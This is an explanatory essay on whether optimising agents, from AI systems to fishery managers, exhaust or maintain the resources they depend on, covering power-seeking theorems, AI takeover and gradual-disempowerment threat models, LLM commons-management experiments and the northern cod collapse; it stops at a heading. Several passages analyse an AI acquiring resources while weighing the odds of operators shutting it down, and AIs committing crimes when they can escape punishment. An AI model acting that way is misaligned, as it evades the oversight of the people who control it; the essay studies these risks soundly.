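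An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal only a third of the time. The same numbers could arise if one road led to three towns and another led to two of them by a shorter route. A driver equally likely to prefer any of the three towns would need the first road only if the best town was the one that the second road doesn't reach.

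The same reasoning can favour keeping things intact. Turner and colleagues suggest that an agent crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it would permanently remove some options. The fishery owner who waited for news about a medicine held back for a similar reason. In both cases the agent protects its own options, which may not be the ones people value. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but acknowledge that they have no formal account of when seeking power disempowers others.

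### Whether resources are worth pursuing

Critics question how much such theorems help predict what real systems will do. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, for instance, Thorstad examines whether they support the claim that AI may soon threaten human existence. One difficulty is that the theorems count every rearrangement of rewards equally, whereas designers choose rewards for a purpose. Real objectives may therefore favour acquisition more or less often than random ones do. Objectives such as profit might favour it more often.

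Another difficulty is that trained agents are seldom optimal. Turner and Tadepalli extend the result to any decision procedure that is *retargetable*. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if, whenever one setting leads to an outcome in the smaller set, rearranging that setting leads to an outcome in the larger one. Some trial-and-error learning procedures qualify. So does choosing an outcome at random, since a random choice is more likely to come from the larger set.

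Turner and Tadepalli's main example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An older learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of reward can redirect it to another room. An algorithm that explores better can be directed to many rooms, and most rewards lead it out of the first. Turner and Tadepalli infer that training methods become more retargetable as they improve. They also caution that an agent does not necessarily come to pursue the reward that shaped it during training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an argument about incentives has to identify the criterion a deployed system follows, which may not be its training reward.

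The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a more basic objection in *Instrumental Divergence*, which is that it may not be rational to pursue resources even if they would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because the attempt takes years and will probably fail. An agent whose only aim is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible should not stop to gather resources first.

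Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to please the agent, that strong likes are as probable as equally strong dislikes, and that its attitudes to different outcomes are independent. In any one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. But when there are more options or several choices in a row, Gallow finds that the agent tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its desires, and acts that lead to more choices later.

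A bias towards having more choices can conflict with self-preservation. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most plans involve playing at least once, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

Gallow reaches different conclusions from Turner and colleagues partly because his agent can have desires about anything, including how it achieves a result. It might hate taking resources as easily as it might enjoy having them. This is a fair way to represent complete ignorance about an agent, but it poorly describes a fixed measure such as tonnes of fish, because the tonnage is the same however the company obtains the fish. Measures of output usually leave out the methods, so they don't include the possible dislike of taking resources that balances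 Gallow's result. His point about costs still applies to them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states precisely what follows without any costs. Let Π₁ be the set of plans open to an agent now, and Π₂ a larger set that includes all of them. If the old plans remain available at no extra cost and keep their values, then

the best value in Π₂ ≥ the best value in Π₁.

The extra options might add nothing, and the agent might use them badly. In practice, acquiring resources also takes time and can provoke other people.

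Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task worth 100, and extra computers would raise this to 90%. Getting the computers costs 5, and there is a probability q that the attempt alarms the operators, who then shut the agent down. Trying to get them is worth

90(1 − q) − 5,

compared with 80 for carrying on as before. The attempt pays only if q is below about 5.6%. A more capable agent might find cheaper computers or attract less attention, so an acquisition that is not worthwhile for a weak agent may be worthwhile for a strong one.

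Gallow warns against assuming that intelligent agents can acquire resources with little downside, because what counts as a downside depends on what an agent wants. That is true of effort or dislike, but the probability of being caught does not depend on the agent's desires. Instrumental convergence is therefore a better guide to agents close to overwhelming power than to weaker ones. For weaker agents, it may not even be clear which option brings more power, since money, allies and secrecy each help with different goals.

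### When an optimiser keeps what it needs

The same reasoning that leads an agent to take resources can also lead it to maintain them. An agent keeps a factory, a workforce or an ecosystem for as long as each is the most efficient source of something it needs. In the earlier example, an owner could replace income from fish with interest from a bank, but an agent that needs the output itself has to find another way to produce it.

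Suppose a company spends 10 a year keeping a workforce healthy and trained. Machines that could do the same work cost 60 to buy and 6 a year to run, so replacing the workers would save 4 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, saving 4 a year forever is worth 40 today, which is less than the purchase price, so the company keeps the workers. At 5%, it is worth 80, so the company buys the machines.

Patience led the fishery's owner to keep more fish, but here it has the opposite effect. A patient company is more willing to pay for a substitute whose savings arrive over many years. This weakens Thompson's argument that a long-lived machine would keep taxing people instead of seizing everything they own. If the machine could replace human production with a one-time investment, its patience would be a reason to do so.

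An optimiser that has found a substitute may stop paying for the original's upkeep without destroying it, and any workers it replaced may find another employer. It has a reason to destroy the original if it can use the land or materials, and a reason to act against the people it no longer needs if they might interfere with it. If the substitute might fail, the optimiser has a reason to keep the original in reserve.

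Punishment can stop deterring an optimiser in the same way. Hibbard imagines a chief executive who tells a powerful AI to maximise profits. The AI avoids killing and stealing as long as it expects the legal consequences to reduce profits, but it commits these crimes if it finds a way to escape punishment.

The AI researchers Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall argue that trade and cooperation are useful for most goals too, so intelligent machines would tend to behave ethically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent will trade if that is the easiest way to get resources from people. But in their model, as in Bostrom's example of a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi, the agent stops cooperating once it can get more by force.

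### Gans's argument for self-restraint

The economist Joshua Gans offers a reason for restraint that does not depend on needing people. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models a "jungle" economy in which the strong can take everything from the weak. He ranks people by strength from 0 to 1, with f(s) for the resources held at strength s. A paperclip-making AI can acquire strength y at a cost of c(y), and it chooses y to maximise

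∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y).

If people hold equal shares of a total of 1 and strength y costs y²/4, the AI takes everything. If strength y instead costs y², the AI stops after robbing the weaker half, because taking more would cost more than it gained.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining strength requires an AI that specialises in gaining strength. To gain strength, the paperclip AI would therefore have to create an AI stronger than itself whose only goal is more strength. That specialist would keep all the resources, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches the specialist on. It has the same problem controlling the specialist that people have controlling AI.

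The paperclip AI can still create research assistants, because they cannot seize anything. Gans concludes that the AI would have to get its resources through voluntary trade, so its existence could not make people worse off.

Gans acknowledges that the argument fails if an AI can become stronger while keeping its own goal. He doubts that telling the specialist to hand over whatever it takes would work, because a specialist that was unsure whether it had finished might keep collecting resources. But an AI might avoid the problem by running more copies of itself, or by using tools that have no goals of their own. The restraint also depends on foresight. People who recognise the control problem sometimes build powerful systems anyway, and an AI could make the same misjudgement.

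Even if the self-restraint holds, voluntary trade can harm people who take no part in it. A fleet that sells its whole catch to willing buyers can still leave no fish for everyone else. An AI that bought land and energy at market prices could make both too expensive for some people. Gans's argument may rule out conquest, but people could still lose the surroundings they depend on.

### What a model of extinction must contain

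In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what kind of model could settle such disputes. They consider the hypothesis that pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction, which they call the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law". They take no position on whether it is true. The weak version does not specify how much optimisation would be needed, so someone could accept it and still expect no real AI to reach that level.

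One argument that an optimiser could destroy the environment people depend on has four steps. People cannot specify their values perfectly. An agent with an imperfect goal has reasons to disrupt its environment, because it could dismantle almost anything for resources. Enough disruption would kill everyone, since human bodies depend on the environment. And a sufficiently powerful agent could get around restrictions on its actions.

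A model that is useful for judging this argument needs a feature for each step:

- Concepts such as "human" and "harm" must arise from the details of the world, and the model must not simply supply them as labels.
- The agent must be able to alter or dismantle virtually any part of the world.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- There must be a possible way around restrictions. The agent might copy itself, for instance, or work through other agents that respond flexibly.

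The model's designers must also have tried to make it reasonably accurate. To prove anything with it, experts must be able to find plans and show rigorously that the plans are nearly optimal.

The theorems about resources and power do not meet all these conditions. In the Bit Universe, the agent can burn every cell, but no people depend on those cells to live. In Turner and colleagues' examples, states such as "shutdown" are labels from outside the model. Reassuring models have similar gaps. In Gans's, resources change hands, but nobody's survival depends on a habitat. A simple model can still test one step of the argument, and Kovarik and colleagues suggest dividing the problem this way. But neither the theorems nor the reassuring models can establish how probable extinction is.

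Kovarik and colleagues fear that any model with all the necessary features would be too complex to solve, while experiments might require building the dangerous systems. They expect the same difficulty with risks that arise from society as a whole rather than from a single agent.

### When firms and states stop needing people

In a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how this could happen without any single machine seeking power. In his story, companies adopt AI systems to manage their work, and those that automate most grow fastest. They increasingly trade with one another, forming what Critch calls a *production web*. Its activities become too fast and complicated for people to follow, and companies that slow down lose business to those that don't. The web gradually uses up things that people need but machines can do without, such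 as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

This resembles a fishery shared by many fleets. Each company might prefer a world with clean water, but its own restraint would protect little of that water. However, the collapse of a fishery also hurts the fleets, which gives them a reason to agree on limits. Automated companies that don't need drinking water would lack such a reason unless their owners, customers or governments gave them one.

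Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. As AI takes over these roles, institutions would have less reason to look after people. The changes could also reinforce one another, for example if automated companies used their wealth to influence the laws meant to control them.

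Suppose a government that cares only about revenue spends 30 a year on schools and clinics, which raises its wage-tax revenue by 40. If AI takes over three-quarters of paid work and the extra tax falls in proportion, the same spending brings in only 10. The government would then close the schools and clinics, even if taxes on AI companies had made it richer.

People could still find work through *comparative advantage*, but this does not guarantee a living wage. Even if machines are better at everything, both sides can gain when people do the jobs in which they are least far behind. But if a person produces goods worth 5 a day and needs land and energy to live that a machine could use to produce goods worth 8, wages would not cover the cost of living. People who already own the land and energy, or shares in automated companies, would be much safer, as long as courts and governments continued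 to enforce their property rights.

Another objection is that real governments don't just maximise revenue. Many spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom do little paid work. Pensioners can vote, and younger people support this spending partly because they expect to grow old themselves. Voters and shareholders can also change institutions' objectives as the economy changes.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses this point to challenge the claim that disempowerment would be permanent. Handing decisions to AI does not by itself remove people's power to overrule or replace the systems. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why that power would disappear and why people could not recover it. The paper also notes that competition does not always make companies less careful, since legal liability and demand for reliable products can reward caution.

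This is a strong objection to treating the outcome as inevitable, but the power to overrule an institution depends on people who will carry out the decision. A government that automated its offices and factories could still lose an election and hand over power, much as governments do now. If it had also automated its police and army, voters would have to rely on machines to enforce the result.

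## Experiments: artificial agents and the resources they depend on

In theory, a patient agent that knows how its resource regrows will look after it, unless rivals take whatever it spares. Researchers can test this in simulations, where they choose how fast the resource grows, how many agents share it and what objective each agent has, and can run the same simulation many times.

In 2017, Julien Pérolat and colleagues trained agents to gather apples in a simple grid world. Apples regrew faster when more apples remained nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovered. The agents learned by *reinforcement learning*, starting with random actions and gradually doing more of whatever had earned them apples. At first they were too clumsy to do much damage. As they became better at picking, they stripped the patches and the total harvest fell. Their objective stayed the same throughout, so their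 growing skill caused the damage. Later they learned to use a beam that briefly knocked other agents out of the game, and harvests partly recovered once some agents could keep rivals away.

### Five agents and a lake

In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built a similar test for large language models, called GovSim. Five agents running on the same model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes. Each month they privately choose their catches, learn what the others took and then discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes. If fewer than 5 tonnes are left, the fish die out. A game lasts 12 months.

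A full lake can supply 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, or 10 tonnes for each agent. A tonne left in the lake becomes two tonnes a month later, so even a fairly impatient sole owner, with any monthly discount factor above 0.5, would leave 50 tonnes. A selfish agent also has a reason to hold back if the others do. If the other four catch 10 tonnes each, it could take the remaining 60 tonnes once, but catching 10 tonnes a month would bring it 120 over the year.

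Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing test in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept fish in the lake for all 12 months. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and every Llama and Qwen model in the study emptied it within about two months. The successful and unsuccessful models differed largely in the size of their first catch, which the agents choose before they can talk. Groups of agents that took more than about 70% of the fish usually collapsed, while those that took less than 50% survived.

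The lake can recover from a first catch of 70%. The remaining 30 tonnes grow to 60, and if the agents then take only 10 tonnes in total, the lake is full again a month later. The groups that collapsed had either taken nearly everything at once or kept taking too much.

GPT-4o-mini's five copies caught exactly 20 tonnes of fish each, emptying the lake. They shared the fish equally, but they should have divided only the half of the stock that would grow back.

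Curvo and colleagues corrected this with a hint taken from the original study. They told the agents how much they could take in total before the stock would shrink, and asked them to consider what would happen if everyone took more. GPT-4o-mini then caught the full 120 tonnes per agent. GPT-3.5 and both Llama-3 models also survived the year, but the older Llama-2 models still failed. Piatti and colleagues had presented the hint as a moral principle, that you should ask what would happen if everybody acted as you do. But it also gave the agents the limit, so they did not have to calculate it. The improvement therefore does not show whether they had lacked concern for others or had miscalculated.

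Without the hint, GPT-4o kept the lake's fish from dying out but caught only about 71 tonnes per agent, leaving many fish that it could safely have taken. It caught 116 tonnes per agent with the hint.

Mixed groups did worse the more GPT-4o-mini agents they included. A single GPT-4o-mini agent overfished in the first month, but four DeepSeek-V3 agents persuaded it to accept a lower limit, and the lake's fish stock survived. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the stock survived in only one run out of three. With three, it collapsed in the first month of every run, before the other agents could persuade them to fish less.

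Agents that learn by trial and error can also preserve the lake if each is rewarded for the whole group's catch. In *Kant-Q* (2026), such agents preserved it for 12 months and caught 113 tonnes each on average, though some caught much more than others. Their objective resembled that of the sole owner in the fishery model, who bears the whole loss from overfishing.

### A shared energy reserve

GovSim shows that groups often fail, but not how scarce a resource must be before they can't manage it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed an experiment to find out. Four copies of one model play households that generate electricity by day and use it at night. Every night, each household needs 2.75 kilowatt-hours more than it generated, or 11 in total. They can draw this from a shared reserve, which holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours and starts half full.

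The reserve regrows by the same rule as the fish in the Gordon–Schaefer model, fastest when it is half full and not at all when it is empty. Heavy use and deep discharge also wear down its capacity. Each agent can add its own surplus to the reserve or switch off up to 3 kilowatt-hours of flexible demand. If the reserve runs short, the agents have to buy expensive backup power.

Each agent is instructed to keep its own electricity supply going for as long as the run lasts. The prompt includes a warning that drawing the reserve down heavily will reduce its future capacity "for everyone, including you", but no instruction to cooperate or protect the reserve. The agents can see the reserve's current energy level and how much it is about to regain. They cannot communicate or see what the others have done, and they are not told that the run will last 24 rounds.

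In the main experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed only how fast the reserve regrew. They describe each setting by ρ, the households' combined nightly shortfall divided by the most energy the reserve can regain in a round. If ρ is 1 or less, the reserve can cover the shortfall indefinitely. If ρ is above 1, the agents have to cut back or add energy of their own.

The main measure of damage is the *reserve gap*, which is how far the reserve fell below the level at which it grows fastest, as a proportion of that level and averaged over the run. A gap of 0 means the reserve never fell below that level, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty. The table gives averages over ten runs for each model, followed by a calculated benchmark for self-interested agents.

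| | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1.0 | ρ = 1.1 | ρ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Self-interested benchmark, discount factor 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| Self-interested benchmark, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could cover their needs and overdrew it when it could not. The change was so sharp that, for each model, every run at ρ = 1.1 had a larger gap than every run at ρ = 1.0. At ρ = 1.2, the reserve was nearly empty by the end of 29 of the 30 runs. Agents bought over 93% of their backup power in the second half of the run because they had drawn down the reserve earlier.

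The agents could have avoided this if each had switched off only about half a kilowatt-hour of its flexible demand a round. At ρ = 1.2, the reserve can regain about 9.2 kilowatt-hours a round, enough to cover the rest of the 11 kilowatt-hour shortfall. But an empty reserve does not regrow, so every agent is left short by the full 2.75 kilowatt-hours a night.

When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues made the reserve regrow faster but raised demand to keep ρ at 1.2, the gaps were even larger, at 0.63 for GPT and Gemini and 0.72 for Grok. Asking the models to reason for longer helped only Gemini, whose gap at ρ = 1.2 fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's and Grok's gaps barely changed.

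### Impatience, or no plan at all

Depletion alone would not show that the agents had made a mistake. In the fishery model, an impatient owner can do best by stripping the stock, and a few patient rivals can together ruin it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore calculated what ideal agents would do with the same reserve.

In one benchmark, a single planner serves all four households. At a discount factor of 0.95 per round, the planner keeps the reserve at or above the level at which it grows fastest in every setting, so depletion was avoidable. In the other benchmark, each household looks after only itself. At 0.95 these households also preserve the reserve, so self-interest does not explain the models' behaviour. At 0.90 they run it down about as far as Grok did. Service 12 rounds ahead counts for 54% of its value at 0.95 and 28% at 0.90.

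Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers, but they apply this conclusion only to how the reserve changed over time. Poor planning, a limited understanding of how the reserve regrows or a failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern.

The simplest of these explanations fits Grok closely. Under it, each agent stores all its daytime surplus in its own battery, switches nothing off, and draws whatever it still lacks from the reserve. With the study's settings for ρ = 1.2, and ignoring wear, this rule leaves the reserve practically empty in round 14 and gives a gap of 0.58. Grok's reserves ran dry in round 14 on average, with a gap of 0.576. Its requests over the first 12 rounds also match the rule, at 1.11 times the most the reserve could regain.

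Grok's copies may therefore have just covered each night's shortfall until the energy ran out. An agent that follows such a rule doesn't weigh the present against the future, so the result is weak evidence that strong optimisation destroys resources. It is better evidence that telling an agent to keep itself going doesn't ensure that it will look after the resource it depends on, even when the prompt explains the danger.

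The benchmarks are also approximate. They cover only agents that contribute, draw and switch off fixed proportions every round, and the search for the selfish solution was not exhaustive. They assume unlimited rounds, whereas the models played 24. The study tested only one prompt and never mixed different models.

Model size also matters, though Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not list it as a limitation. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are small models within their families. In the fishing game, GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake while the full GPT-4o kept the fish population from collapsing, so larger models might also have managed the energy reserve better.

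### One bad month

An agent that usually gets the calculation right can still destroy a resource, because a single mistake may be enough. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Theory of Scene* when they ran GovSim for 120 rounds instead of 12. Their agents could not talk to each other, all ran on the same mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and differed only in their labels.

Yuan and colleagues tested a prompting method called Theory of Scene, which tells each agent to work out from the situation how the group should divide the task and then to do its own part. In 12-round games, groups prompted this way survived for 85% of the game on average, compared with 26% for groups whose agents simply reasoned about their next move. Groups whose agents tried to predict what the others would do survived for only 32%, since expecting the others to take a lot gave each agent a reason to take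 it first.

Some of the agents without the new prompt correctly worked out that half the stock, if left, would grow back to full size, and then each of them asked for the other half. This would have worked for a sole owner, but with five agents it meant asking for two and a half times as many fish as there were.

In the 120-round fishing game, Theory of Scene groups kept the lake full until near the end and then emptied it. Emptying it was the best strategy because they knew when the game would end. Anyone who saw only the final rounds might mistake this for a failure to plan.

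GovSim also has versions in which the agents share a pasture or limit pollution, and the same method failed early in both. Half the pasture groups had collapsed by round 12 and half the pollution groups by round 28. Yuan and colleagues traced each collapse to a single round in which the agents divided the whole stock between them, instead of only the sustainable half as they had before. GPT-4o-mini made the same mistake in its first month.

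If the chance of such a slip was the same in every round, these figures imply a chance of about 6% per round in the pasture and 2.5% in the pollution game. To have a 90% chance of surviving 120 rounds, a group would need to reduce the chance to below about 0.09% per round, or less than one slip per thousand rounds. An agent can therefore score well in a short test and still be almost certain to destroy a resource that it manages for years. The danger arises because the resource cannot recover. If an empty lake were restocked each month, the agents would lose only one month's fish from the same slip.

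Long runs can also expose problems in agents that work alone, where competition cannot explain the failures. In 2025, Roland Pihlakas and colleagues published BioBlue, a set of tests in which a language model manages a renewable resource or keeps a quantity near a target. The second task is called *homeostasis*, as when a body regulates its temperature, and going above the target is as bad as falling short. The models often did well at first but later began pushing a quantity up without limit, as though more were always better, and they seldom recovered. This happened mostly when they had several objectives to balance.

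Agents can also lose a resource because they refuse to sacrifice one another. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version of GovSim in which agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. In the hardest setting, the lake cannot feed all five agents. They readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing a member, but they almost never passed them.

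### Tests of newer models

Many GovSim studies have used models well behind the strongest of their time. As late as August 2026, for example, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ran GovSim with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The most capable models of late 2026 may not fail in the same way, since calculating regrowth is the sort of ability that has improved.

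Some evidence comes from single decisions made by current models. In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) gave models invented management decisions in which one option would irreversibly harm people, nature or the AI system's own future for a short-term gain, and another would benefit everyone. They presented the decisions at six levels of pressure. At the higher levels, the prompts included a single figure as the only measure of success, a threat to shut the model down or an instruction to ignore side effects.

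An ordinary Qwen model with 30 billion parameters chose the irreversible option in about 25% of cases, averaged over these levels. When Northen and Wang told it to talk warmly about sustainability but base its choice on the short-term business figure, it chose the irreversible option in about 97%. In a separate comparison of 21 current models, the best scored too close to zero for the test to distinguish them.

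The strongest models are therefore good at refusing a plainly destructive trade, at least when someone presents it as a choice between two options. Overharvesting seldom involves such a clear choice. In the energy experiment, no single night's request was obviously harmful, and the reserve ran down because the agents kept making similar requests. A model could pass all of Northen and Wang's tests and still drain a reserve through repeated requests of this kind.

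### Agents that learn to farm

The best experimental evidence for the opposing view comes from agents that improved the land they lived on. In *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) placed small groups of learning agents in a grid world with three kinds of plant. The crop is nourishing but rare, because a weed with no value to the agents crowds it out. A wild plant appears at random and provides a little food without any work. The agents can move seeds, carry water, harvest and pull up plants, but they are not told to farm. Each is rewarded only for what it eats, minus a small penalty for some actions.

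The agents began as foragers, but over hundreds of thousands of practice games, groups of four settled near the water and started to farm. They pulled up weeds in summer and spread seeds and water in winter. The crop became far more plentiful than if the agents had left the land alone.

This happened only if the agents gave enough weight to the future. The successful groups had a discount factor of 0.999 per step, and a year of one summer and one winter lasted 40 steps, so food a year away kept 96% of its value. At a factor of 0.9, it would have kept about 1.5%, and almost no work on next year's crop would have been worthwhile. Wild food also had to be scarce. When it was plentiful, even patient agents kept foraging and never learned that they could farm, although farming would have fed them better.

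When Hamon and colleagues gradually made wild food scarce and then plentiful again, groups of agents that had taken up farming kept farming.

Larger groups had the same problem as the fishing fleets. With more than about five agents, farming never became established because some agents ate the crop without helping to grow it. Letting the agents stay where they were between games, instead of scattering them at random, raised this limit to about ten.

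Hamon and colleagues then let well-fed agents produce copies of themselves, while poorly fed agents died. Farming spread even though agents that ate without working could also multiply, and the population grew to the simulation's limit of 32. Copying successful agents helped those that looked after a shared resource, whereas in Krueger and colleagues' experiments it revealed an incentive to change readers' interests.

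These results show that an agent that maximises only its own reward can learn to improve the parts of its environment that its reward depends on, even if no one tells it to. The crop flourished because the agents ate it, and they cleared the weeds because weeds took up the crop's space. If people had valued the weeds, perhaps as wildflowers, the farm would have been a success for the agents and a loss for the people, as the workshop was when it cut upkeep to the level its output required.

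### A simulated user and its surroundings

The agents in these experiments acted on plants, fish or energy, but an optimiser can also change a person's surroundings. Lehman (2023), in *Machine Love*, simulated this in a small grid world of the kind researchers also use to test penalties for side effects. A simulated user wanders around the grid trying to meet five needs based on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, starting with basic needs such as food and safety before moving on to belonging, esteem and self-fulfilment.

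Some squares of the grid satisfy a need. Each has a *salience* (how strongly it attracts the user) and a rate at which it satisfies the need. In a supportive world, the most attractive squares are also the most satisfying. Lehman then added squares that were very attractive but only slowly satisfied the need to belong, to represent social media feeds that hold lonely people's attention but give them little company. The user spent more time on these squares and met fewer of its needs overall.

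The user gets stuck because a low-quality square restores a need only slightly faster than it drains. If each need drains by one point a step and the user must regain 12 points of belonging before moving on, a square that supplies 4 points a step gives a net gain of 3, so the user leaves after 4 steps. A square that supplies 2 points gives a net gain of 1 and holds the user for 12 steps. Halving the quality of the square therefore triples the time the user spends there. During those 12 steps, each of its other needs drains by 12 points instead of 4, and the user may have to go back for food or safety before it reaches the higher needs.

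In a second experiment, an optimiser redesigned the world while the user's behaviour stayed fixed. The optimiser could change how many belonging squares there were, how attractive they were and how well they worked. When it maximised the number of needs met, the time the user spent on the squares also rose, because a satisfied user wanders less. When it maximised the time spent, both measures rose at first. The optimiser then filled the world with attractive squares that hardly worked, because these held the user even longer, and the user's well-being fell.

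The user bears the entire loss here. The optimiser depends on the user coming back, whether or not the user is well, so this dependence gave the user little protection. The farmers' dependence on their crop, by contrast, made the crop thrive. Lehman's user cannot leave the grid. If the user could leave, the optimiser would have an incentive to offer something better.

### How much the rules decide

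Lehman describes these results as intuitive given the assumptions. He built a user who prefers attractive squares to satisfying ones, then let an optimiser make the two different. The simulation shows that these assumptions are enough to turn a helpful world into a harmful one, and how this happens. It provides no evidence about how often real users behave this way. The farming agents succeeded partly because their designers had made watering and weeding effective.

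The energy experiment depends less on its designers' expectations, because they did not write the agents' behaviour. Unlike researchers studying a real fishery, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could change the rate of regrowth while keeping everything else the same, repeat each run ten times, and calculate what a perfect planner would have done with the same reserve.

Language models respond to the story as well as to the numbers. Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematics of the fishing game but changed the story to a shared house where rubbish builds up and the housemates have to take it out. Of the 11 models they tried in both versions, 3 survived every run as fishers and 8 as housemates. The fishing and pasture games are also mathematically equivalent, yet Yuan and colleagues' best method survived for 99% of the fishing game and only 72% of the pasture game. A model's score in the fishing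 game is therefore weak evidence of how it would manage an actual fleet.

Simulated resources also tend to be simpler than real ones. The agents in GovSim know exactly how many fish are in the lake and how fast they multiply, which makes the test easier than the real task, where managers have to estimate both. The test is harder in another way, because the last tonne of fish costs no more to catch than the first, so rising costs never protect the stock.

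## Records: fisheries and forests managed for one number

Off Newfoundland in the 1980s, the managers of a real fishery badly overestimated how many fish they had.

### The northern cod

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. Emery (1992), in *The Northern Cod Crisis*, puts the catch in the century before 1950 at about 250,000 tonnes a year, with no obvious sign of decline. European trawlers then began fishing the deep water where the cod gather in winter. The catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, when foreign ships took most of it, and had fallen to 138,000 tonnes ten years later. This first decline resembles the open fishery in Gordon's model, because no single country could limit the fleets.

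An international commission introduced quotas in 1973. The commission based them on F_max, the fishing rate that gives the maximum yield, as Baird, Bishop and Murphy explain in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*. The quotas were too high for the fleets to fill, so they did not limit the catch.

In 1977 Canada took control of fishing out to 200 nautical miles and adopted a more cautious rule, called F₀.₁. Each additional unit of fishing effort adds less to the long-run yield from a generation of fish. The rule limits effort to the point where an extra unit adds a tenth as much as it would in an unfished stock. For northern cod, this meant catching about 16% of the exploitable fish each year. Until 1983 managers aimed for only 80% of the F₀.₁ fishing rate so that the stock could rebuild.

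| Year | Quota (thousand tonnes) | Catch (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 300 | 214 |
| 1978 | 135 | 138 |
| 1984 | 266 | 232 |
| 1988 | 266 | 269 |
| 1989 | 235 | 253 |
| 1990 | 199 | 219 |
| 1991 | 190 | 150 |
| 1992 | 120 | Canadian fishery closed in July |

(The catches from 1989 onwards are provisional.)

A rule that takes a fixed share of the stock should protect it, because the quota falls when the stock does, but only if managers know how big the stock is. Canadian scientists estimated its size from the catch rates of commercial trawlers and from research surveys. The surveys always gave lower estimates, and the scientists usually settled on a figure about midway between the two.

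The trawlers' catch rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, but Baird and colleagues attribute part of the rise to more efficient fishing. The 1986 survey then found far more cod than the previous two. The scientists had reason to believe the new figure, because unusually cold water might have kept cod away from the earlier surveys. In 1987 they estimated that there were about 1.5 million tonnes of cod aged four and over. By 1990 they thought the true figure for 1986 was only about 60% of their earlier estimate. With an error of that size, a quota meant to take 16% of the fish takes about 27%.

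*Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* re-examines the claim that trust in catch rates was a major cause of the cod collapse. It notes that researchers have not checked every supposed lesson of the collapse against the data.

### What officials did when they knew

By early 1989 the scientists had found their mistake. They calculated that the F₀.₁ rule now allowed a catch of only 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous quota. The fisheries minister set the quota at 235,000 tonnes, which he expected to limit job losses and keep the stock near its present size. A review panel under Leslie Harris urged an immediate further cut in 1990, but the minister rejected it because of the hardship it would cause that year.

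The managers abandoned a fairly cautious rule when following it became painful, so they did not maximise a fixed objective until the stock collapsed. Lilly, Shelton and colleagues (1999), in *An assessment of the cod stock in NAFO Divisions 2J+3KL*, cite simulations in which this decision turned what might have been a severe decline into a collapse. The simulations depend on assumptions about how the stock would have responded, but they come closer than the catch record to showing what a different choice would have done.

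Foreign boats also continued to compete for the cod, since part of its range lies outside the 200-mile zone. Canadian officials estimated that foreign boats caught 48,900 tonnes there in 1991. Canadian boats caught about 120,000 tonnes that year.

In 1992 Emery reported that the spawning stock had shrunk from 1.6 million tonnes in the early 1960s to about 400,000, and then, within four years, to between 72,000 and 110,000. Canada closed the fishery that July. The earlier short-term choice had been meant to protect jobs, but about 19,000 fishermen and fish-plant workers now needed emergency payments.

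### Fishing, cold water or hunger

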